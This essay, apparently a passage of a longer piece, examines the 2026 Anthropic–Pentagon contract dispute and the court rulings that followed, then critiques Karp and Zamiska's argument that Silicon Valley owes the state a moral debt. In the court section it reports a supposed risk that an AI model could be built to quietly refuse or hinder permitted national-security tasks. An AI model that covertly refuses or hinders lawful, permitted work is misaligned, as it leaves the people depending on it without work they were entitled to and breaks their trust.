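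In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to add language permitting "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. Anthropic would not agree. On 24 February Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract, to declare the company a supply chain risk or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

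The label also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the label did not affect the vast majority of customers, because it did not apply to their work for other clients.

The disagreement was substantive because the law permits some of what Anthropic wanted to forbid. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say the government may buy personal data from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance of Americans. Agreeing to "any lawful use" therefore means allowing this practice.

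Two courts have since reached opposite results on separate legal grounds. In August a federal judge in California held that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the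 full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

The majority's reasoning is close to Karp and Zamiska's fear. A supplier that disapproves of a use could design its software to hinder that use, and the armed forces might discover this only when they needed the software. The judges decided that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to worry about this, but they did not find that Anthropic had done it or planned to.

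Anthropic did not refuse to work for the military, however. It offered its models for all but two uses, and the Pentagon ended the arrangement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained about the terms, saying that one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted", according to Breaking Defense. The National Security Agency was reportedly still using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, after the ban. Google likewise gave up weapons work in 2018 but kept other military work. Karp and Zamiska's warning fits a company that keeps its models from the armed forces altogether, and none of the leading American AI companies did that in 2026.

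Anthropic's competitors went further and accepted the Pentagon's language. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Google's contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, believes Google must even remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. The full terms of most contracts remain secret. Senator Warren's office, in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), complained in July that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse.

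These agreements are strong evidence that companies will supply the military, but weaker evidence that they wanted to do so on those terms. The Pentagon had just shown what could happen to a company that refused, and Nolan reports that Google could cite the legal and business risks of turning the Pentagon down. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before it made its own deal. After customers and staff protested, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

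Many engineers did object. In February, two coalitions including workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse unrestricted military use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a legal brief (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's classified contract when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" works with the armed forces.

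In 2018 a similar protest had changed Google's policy. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened engineers' bargaining power, and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists staff used to organise. Karp and Zamiska were partly right about the engineers, since some still object to certain military uses, but they overestimated how much control engineers still had over what their employers sell.

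Many Americans share those engineers' wish for limits. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026, in which only 29 per cent said that companies must give the military full access to their technology. On AI-controlled weapons, 49 per cent supported research without deployment, and 21 per cent favoured deployment. Karp and Zamiska blame the Valley's reluctance on an elite that drifted away from the public, but on this question the engineers who signed the letters were closer to the public than the Pentagon was.

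## Whether the Valley owes the state a debt, and what repaying it would mean

Karp and Zamiska could be wrong about when and why the Valley turned to consumers and still be right that its engineers have a duty to the state. They want engineers to help defend the country and say what it stands for. They also want the government to work more like a software company.

Karp and Zamiska develop their remedies less fully than their complaint. In his American Affairs essay, Tanner Greer finds only one concrete proposal for binding talented people to the nation, a core curriculum on the Western tradition at leading universities. Their advice to government is also vague enough to fit very different reforms. The American Conservative suggests that DOGE, the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk led in 2025, put it into practice. Kabaservice (2026), in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern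 Establishment*, an essay for the Niskanen Center think tank, calls DOGE "feckless and destructive". He prefers the Pentagon's innovation unit in Silicon Valley, where small teams worked around the department's bureaucracy under several administrations.

### The "moral debt" of April 2026

In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X. It drew 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. Only some of the points concern the partnership:

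- Silicon Valley owes "a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible", and its engineers must take part in the nation's defence.
- Someone will build AI weapons, so what matters is who builds them and why.
- "Free email is not enough." The public will forgive a decadent ruling class only if it delivers economic growth and security.
- Silicon Valley must help to deal with violent crime.
- The country should consider moving away from an all-volunteer force.
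- Public servants should earn competitive pay.

The International Bar Association's *Palantir and the rule of law* notes that in the book, the industry's duty was to the state and covered everything from military software to medical research. In the first point of the 2026 version, the duty is to the country, and defence is the only way named to repay it.

Most of the outrage concerned other points, especially the claim that some cultures are "regressive and harmful". DW's *Palantir* (2026) quotes Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, who called the post "Technofascism pure!" and urged Europe to divest from the company. The political scientist Daniel Drezner was calmer. In *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, he called some of the points "perfectly anodyne", citing the one on public servants' pay. In these responses, neither scholar says much about whether the debt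 exists.

### Testing the inference

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. The American state made the Valley's rise possible.
2. People who benefit from such help owe something back.
3. What they owe includes work on the country's defence.
4. So the Valley's founders and engineers ought to do defence work.

The New Republic's charge of question-begging is fair, because Karp and Zamiska put far more effort into the history than into the second and third premises.

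The premise that the state made Silicon Valley possible needs care, because it covers both purchases and gifts. When Apollo's engineers bought chips from Fairchild, they got what they paid for, so the government had no further claim on the company, however badly it had needed the order. Publicly funded research is different. The government paid for the forerunner of the internet, and companies later built on it without paying the government back directly. If there is a debt, it falls more heavily on the internet companies than on the old military suppliers, which helps Karp and Zamiska because the internet companies are the ones they accuse.

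Those companies might answer that they have already repaid the debt. Liberties describes a tacit bargain in which the country left some clever eccentrics alone in the Santa Clara Valley and got extraordinary technologies in return. Karp and Zamiska would reply that free email and food delivery are too little in return for what the country gave. That reply is reasonable for food delivery, but much less so for search engines or cloud computing.

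The second premise has to apply to people who never took the state's money. A programmer born in 1995 signed no contract with DARPA and inherited none. The best reply is that benefiting is enough to create a debt, since her employer depends on the internet, the courts and the peace that the armed forces help to keep. But a florist with a website depends on them too. Founders gained much more, and a debt in proportion to gains would fall far more heavily on billionaires than on their employees. The idea of a debt to the American state also fits awkwardly with an industry that Greer calls "immigrant-heavy", since an engineer who went to school in India at public expense might owe India at least as much.

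Karp and Zamiska's fairness argument does not depend on engineers inheriting a debt from their predecessors, because engineers enjoy military protection today. But everyone else in the country does too, so the argument supports a burden that everyone shares, such as the draft, better than a special duty for engineers.

Few people besides engineers can do the work, and that does single them out. Dessauer makes the sympathetic case this way, writing that the government "once again needs the help of our best and brightest" to lead in AI-driven warfare. This is the best reason in the book for engineers to help, and it doesn't depend on the Valley's past. The army would need them just as much if private investors had paid for every chip and network. Nor would engineers have a duty to work on a useless weapon or an unjust war because the government once funded the Valley's research.

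### Other ways to repay

Taxes are the obvious alternative way to repay the debt. In a January 2026 essay that Kabaservice quotes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic recalls that Rockefeller and Carnegie believed society had contributed enormously to their success and that they needed to give back. Amodei starts from a similar premise to Karp and Zamiska's, but he urges billionaires to support progressive taxation and give away much of their wealth.

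Karp and Zamiska can reply that tax revenue won't build software if the best engineers refuse to write it. But the surveys suggest that only a minority of engineers reject military work outright, which weakens the reply. It is also hard to reconcile with Karp and Zamiska's view of public servants, whom they don't expect to work like "priests" for a higher cause. They want the government to attract better people by paying them properly. Proper pay and simpler contracts could work for programmers too, and Karp and Zamiska don't explain why programmers also need a moral appeal.

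Civilian research should also count as repayment, since the book itself lists medicine among the neglected work. A founder who develops vaccines with federal support would be repaying the debt. Pedersen's personal blog post *A Republic, If You Can Build It* rewrites the manifesto along these lines. He keeps the "moral debt" and the "affirmative obligation" but says they are owed to the world and should be repaid by repairing the country and the planet. His ideal company looks like "a public works department with a research lab attached".

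If Silicon Valley owes the state a debt, its founders have a reason to do something of public value, but not necessarily in defence. The argument for putting defence first is that hospitals and laboratories need a safe country around them. That argument also needs evidence that defence is still the most neglected public good, even after the recent surge of investment in it. Public health may well need engineers more.

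### The country or the government of the day

The book went on sale four weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. In *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future*, a review in The Bulwark, Barthold (2025) says that a year earlier it might have read as "a self-serving but not unreasonable plea" for national pride. Karp and Zamiska want to preserve the advantage of the United States and its allies, but ten days after publication, Trump and his vice president berated Ukraine's president in the Oval Office. Barthold's most charitable verdict is that Karp and Zamiska wrote the book for a different president from the one in office when it was published.

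An engineer who accepted in 2025 that Silicon Valley owed the state a debt had to decide whether it was owed to the government of the day or to the country. A duty to the government changes with each election. An engineer who owes the country may sometimes serve it best by refusing the government, as Anthropic believed it was doing when it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. Palantir's staff have faced this question too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that thirteen former employees published an open letter in 2025 criticising the company's work with the Trump administration.

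Karp's conduct has made the distinction harder to see. He donated to Trump's White House ballroom and to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund, according to Politico reporting cited in Hilden's *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem* (2026). After the Democrats won the November 2026 midterms, he said in an interview Politico published on 11 November that he had been a Democrat all his life. He called Palantir's products "essentially progressive" and said the Democrats had corrected course enough to win back his support in 2028, according to Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026). Palantir had just hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser ahead of possible congressional investigations.

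*Alex Karp's post-election damage control* (Bellack, 2026), a hostile commentary, contrasts Karp's claim that "we are not a political organization" with his earlier praise of Trump and his boast that Palantir was "completely anti-woke". The best defence of Karp is that a military supplier has to work with whomever the voters elect, because armed forces could hardly rely on a company that left after every election it disliked. Palantir has held contracts with the immigration enforcement agency since 2011, under presidents of both parties. But a company can serve successive governments without its chief executive funding or flattering any of them.

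### Palantir's interest in the argument

Many critics think the Valley's supposed duty to the state is a sales pitch. In *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, Karpf (2026) calls the book "little more than a recruitment brochure" and reads its message as a call for the government to spend heavily on Palantir's products. The philosopher Étienne Brown, quoted in the University of Ottawa's *Technofascism*, calls the manifesto "motivated reasoning" that justifies violence Palantir's technology has already made easier.

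The charge plausibly explains why Palantir published the manifesto, though some evidence points the other way. Palantir gained business when Google left Maven, and it would face a stronger rival for Pentagon contracts if Google's engineers took the book's advice. A company that cared only about sales might prefer that its competitors keep objecting to military work.

Palantir gains if the government buys more software or if patriotic graduates apply for its jobs. Its interest is most visible in the third premise, which narrows the many possible ways to repay the country to the one that Palantir sells at a profit. Scientists in the mid-century partnership drew salaries too, so payment alone doesn't disqualify the work as repayment. But Kabaservice recalls the "dollar-a-year men", executives who served the government in the Second World War for a token salary. They gave something up, whereas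 a firm that wins a profitable contract mainly benefits from it.

### Whether the alliance would serve the nation

The American Conservative's reviewer agrees that technology companies should work with the Pentagon, but doubts that more national purpose would do the country good without better judgement about how to use it. He cites Britain in the First World War, when upper-class men volunteered in large numbers and officers were nearly one and a half times as likely to die as ordinary soldiers. These men had the sense of duty that Karp and Zamiska want, but in the reviewer's view it served a disastrous and avoidable war. He wants the Valley's outsiders to challenge American strategy as well as supply weapons, and he complains that the book gives less than a page to the nature of the challenge from China.

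Karp and Zamiska could answer that they do ask engineers to help decide what the nation is for, and that people who stay away have no influence over the result. This answer is weaker in practice than in principle, because the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's two conditions suggests that a supplier may have little room to argue about goals.

Greer asks what those ends are. In *Book Notes*, a post on his blog The Scholar's Stage, he says he often wanted to shake Karp by the jacket and yell, "Tell me something you actually believe!" Karp and Zamiska call for a reassertion of national values without naming them, he writes, and they take no side on disputes such as visas for skilled foreign workers, which bear directly on what the country is.

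He overstates this a little, since Karp and Zamiska take concrete positions, such as rearming Germany and Japan and sharing military service more widely. They might also say that two executives shouldn't define the national project for everyone else. But they ask engineers to devote their careers to that project, and they are the ones who need to answer the question, "inclusion into what?", that ends the manifesto's complaint about pluralism.

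### Two earlier elites

Greer faults the book for not explaining what made earlier technologists patriotic. In American Affairs, he looks for an answer in the industrial elite that led the country from about 1870 to 1930, later known as the Eastern Establishment. He argues that before the Civil War, the richest Americans resembled Karp's picture of the Valley in that they distrusted national power and invested wherever returns were highest. The war brought the Northern upper classes together with rising industrialists and bankers. Between a third and a half of each Harvard class from 1855 to 1861 went to fight, and the Philadelphia Union League, a club for supporters of the Union, equipped nine regiments.

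Afterwards these men had strong material reasons to stay loyal. Republican congresses gave railway and telegraph companies more than 120 million acres of land and protected manufacturers with tariffs. The party kept its other voters with pensions for Union veterans and special protection for wool. Boarding schools and universities then passed the elite's values on to sons who had no memory of the war. Greer concludes that a governing class needs a political coalition, a shared economic base, and institutions and customs of its own.

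The industrialists in this history came to identify with the nation because they had fought for it and because their fortunes depended on its growth. Gratitude for past help played little part. If Greer is right, telling engineers that they owe a debt is unlikely to change many of them.

Kabaservice thinks Greer makes that elite sound more united and more successful than it was. Companies fought each other and often disagreed internally. The president of Corning Glass Works refused to hire "damned college graduates", so his sons recruited scientists behind his back. The era's corporate excesses provoked the Populists, the Progressives and the labour movement, and even Republican presidents supported limits on big business.

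Kabaservice prefers the establishment of the years between 1940 and 1970, which the Depression had humbled and the Second World War had drawn into public service. His model is Henry Stimson, a Republican who served as secretary of war under presidents of both parties. Business leaders of this generation grudgingly accepted higher taxes and some regulation. After Sputnik, the Committee for Economic Development, a business group, pressed for better education and more efficient government, and federal research funding grew tenfold over the next decade. Kabaservice adds that output per person grew faster in these years than between 1870 and 1940, and that society became more equal. The establishment doesn't deserve all the credit for these gains, since the war had wrecked many of America's industrial competitors.

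The period Kabaservice describes suits Karp and Zamiska's argument better than Greer's does. It includes the Manhattan Project, DARPA and Apollo, and Kabaservice counts Vannevar Bush among its establishment figures. Greer's industrialists got land and tariffs from the state, but they had nothing like the research partnership that Karp and Zamiska want to restore.

Today, Greer's model would require the Valley to commit to a political coalition, look after that coalition's other members, and build schools and families that carry the project on for generations. Kabaservice's would require it to stay nonpartisan, accept limits on its profits, and put the nation ahead of its own class. Under his model, the Valley would also need a capable government to work with, and he points out that the Trump administration has cut university research and federal science agencies.

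In May 2026 Kabaservice warned that the defence industry's tilt towards Trump would make Democrats more likely to punish leading technology companies once they regained power. Six months later Palantir was hiring a Democratic adviser. Karp had, by Greer's standard, begun to build a coalition and then backed away after its first serious defeat, while by Kabaservice's he should never have tied the company to a party.
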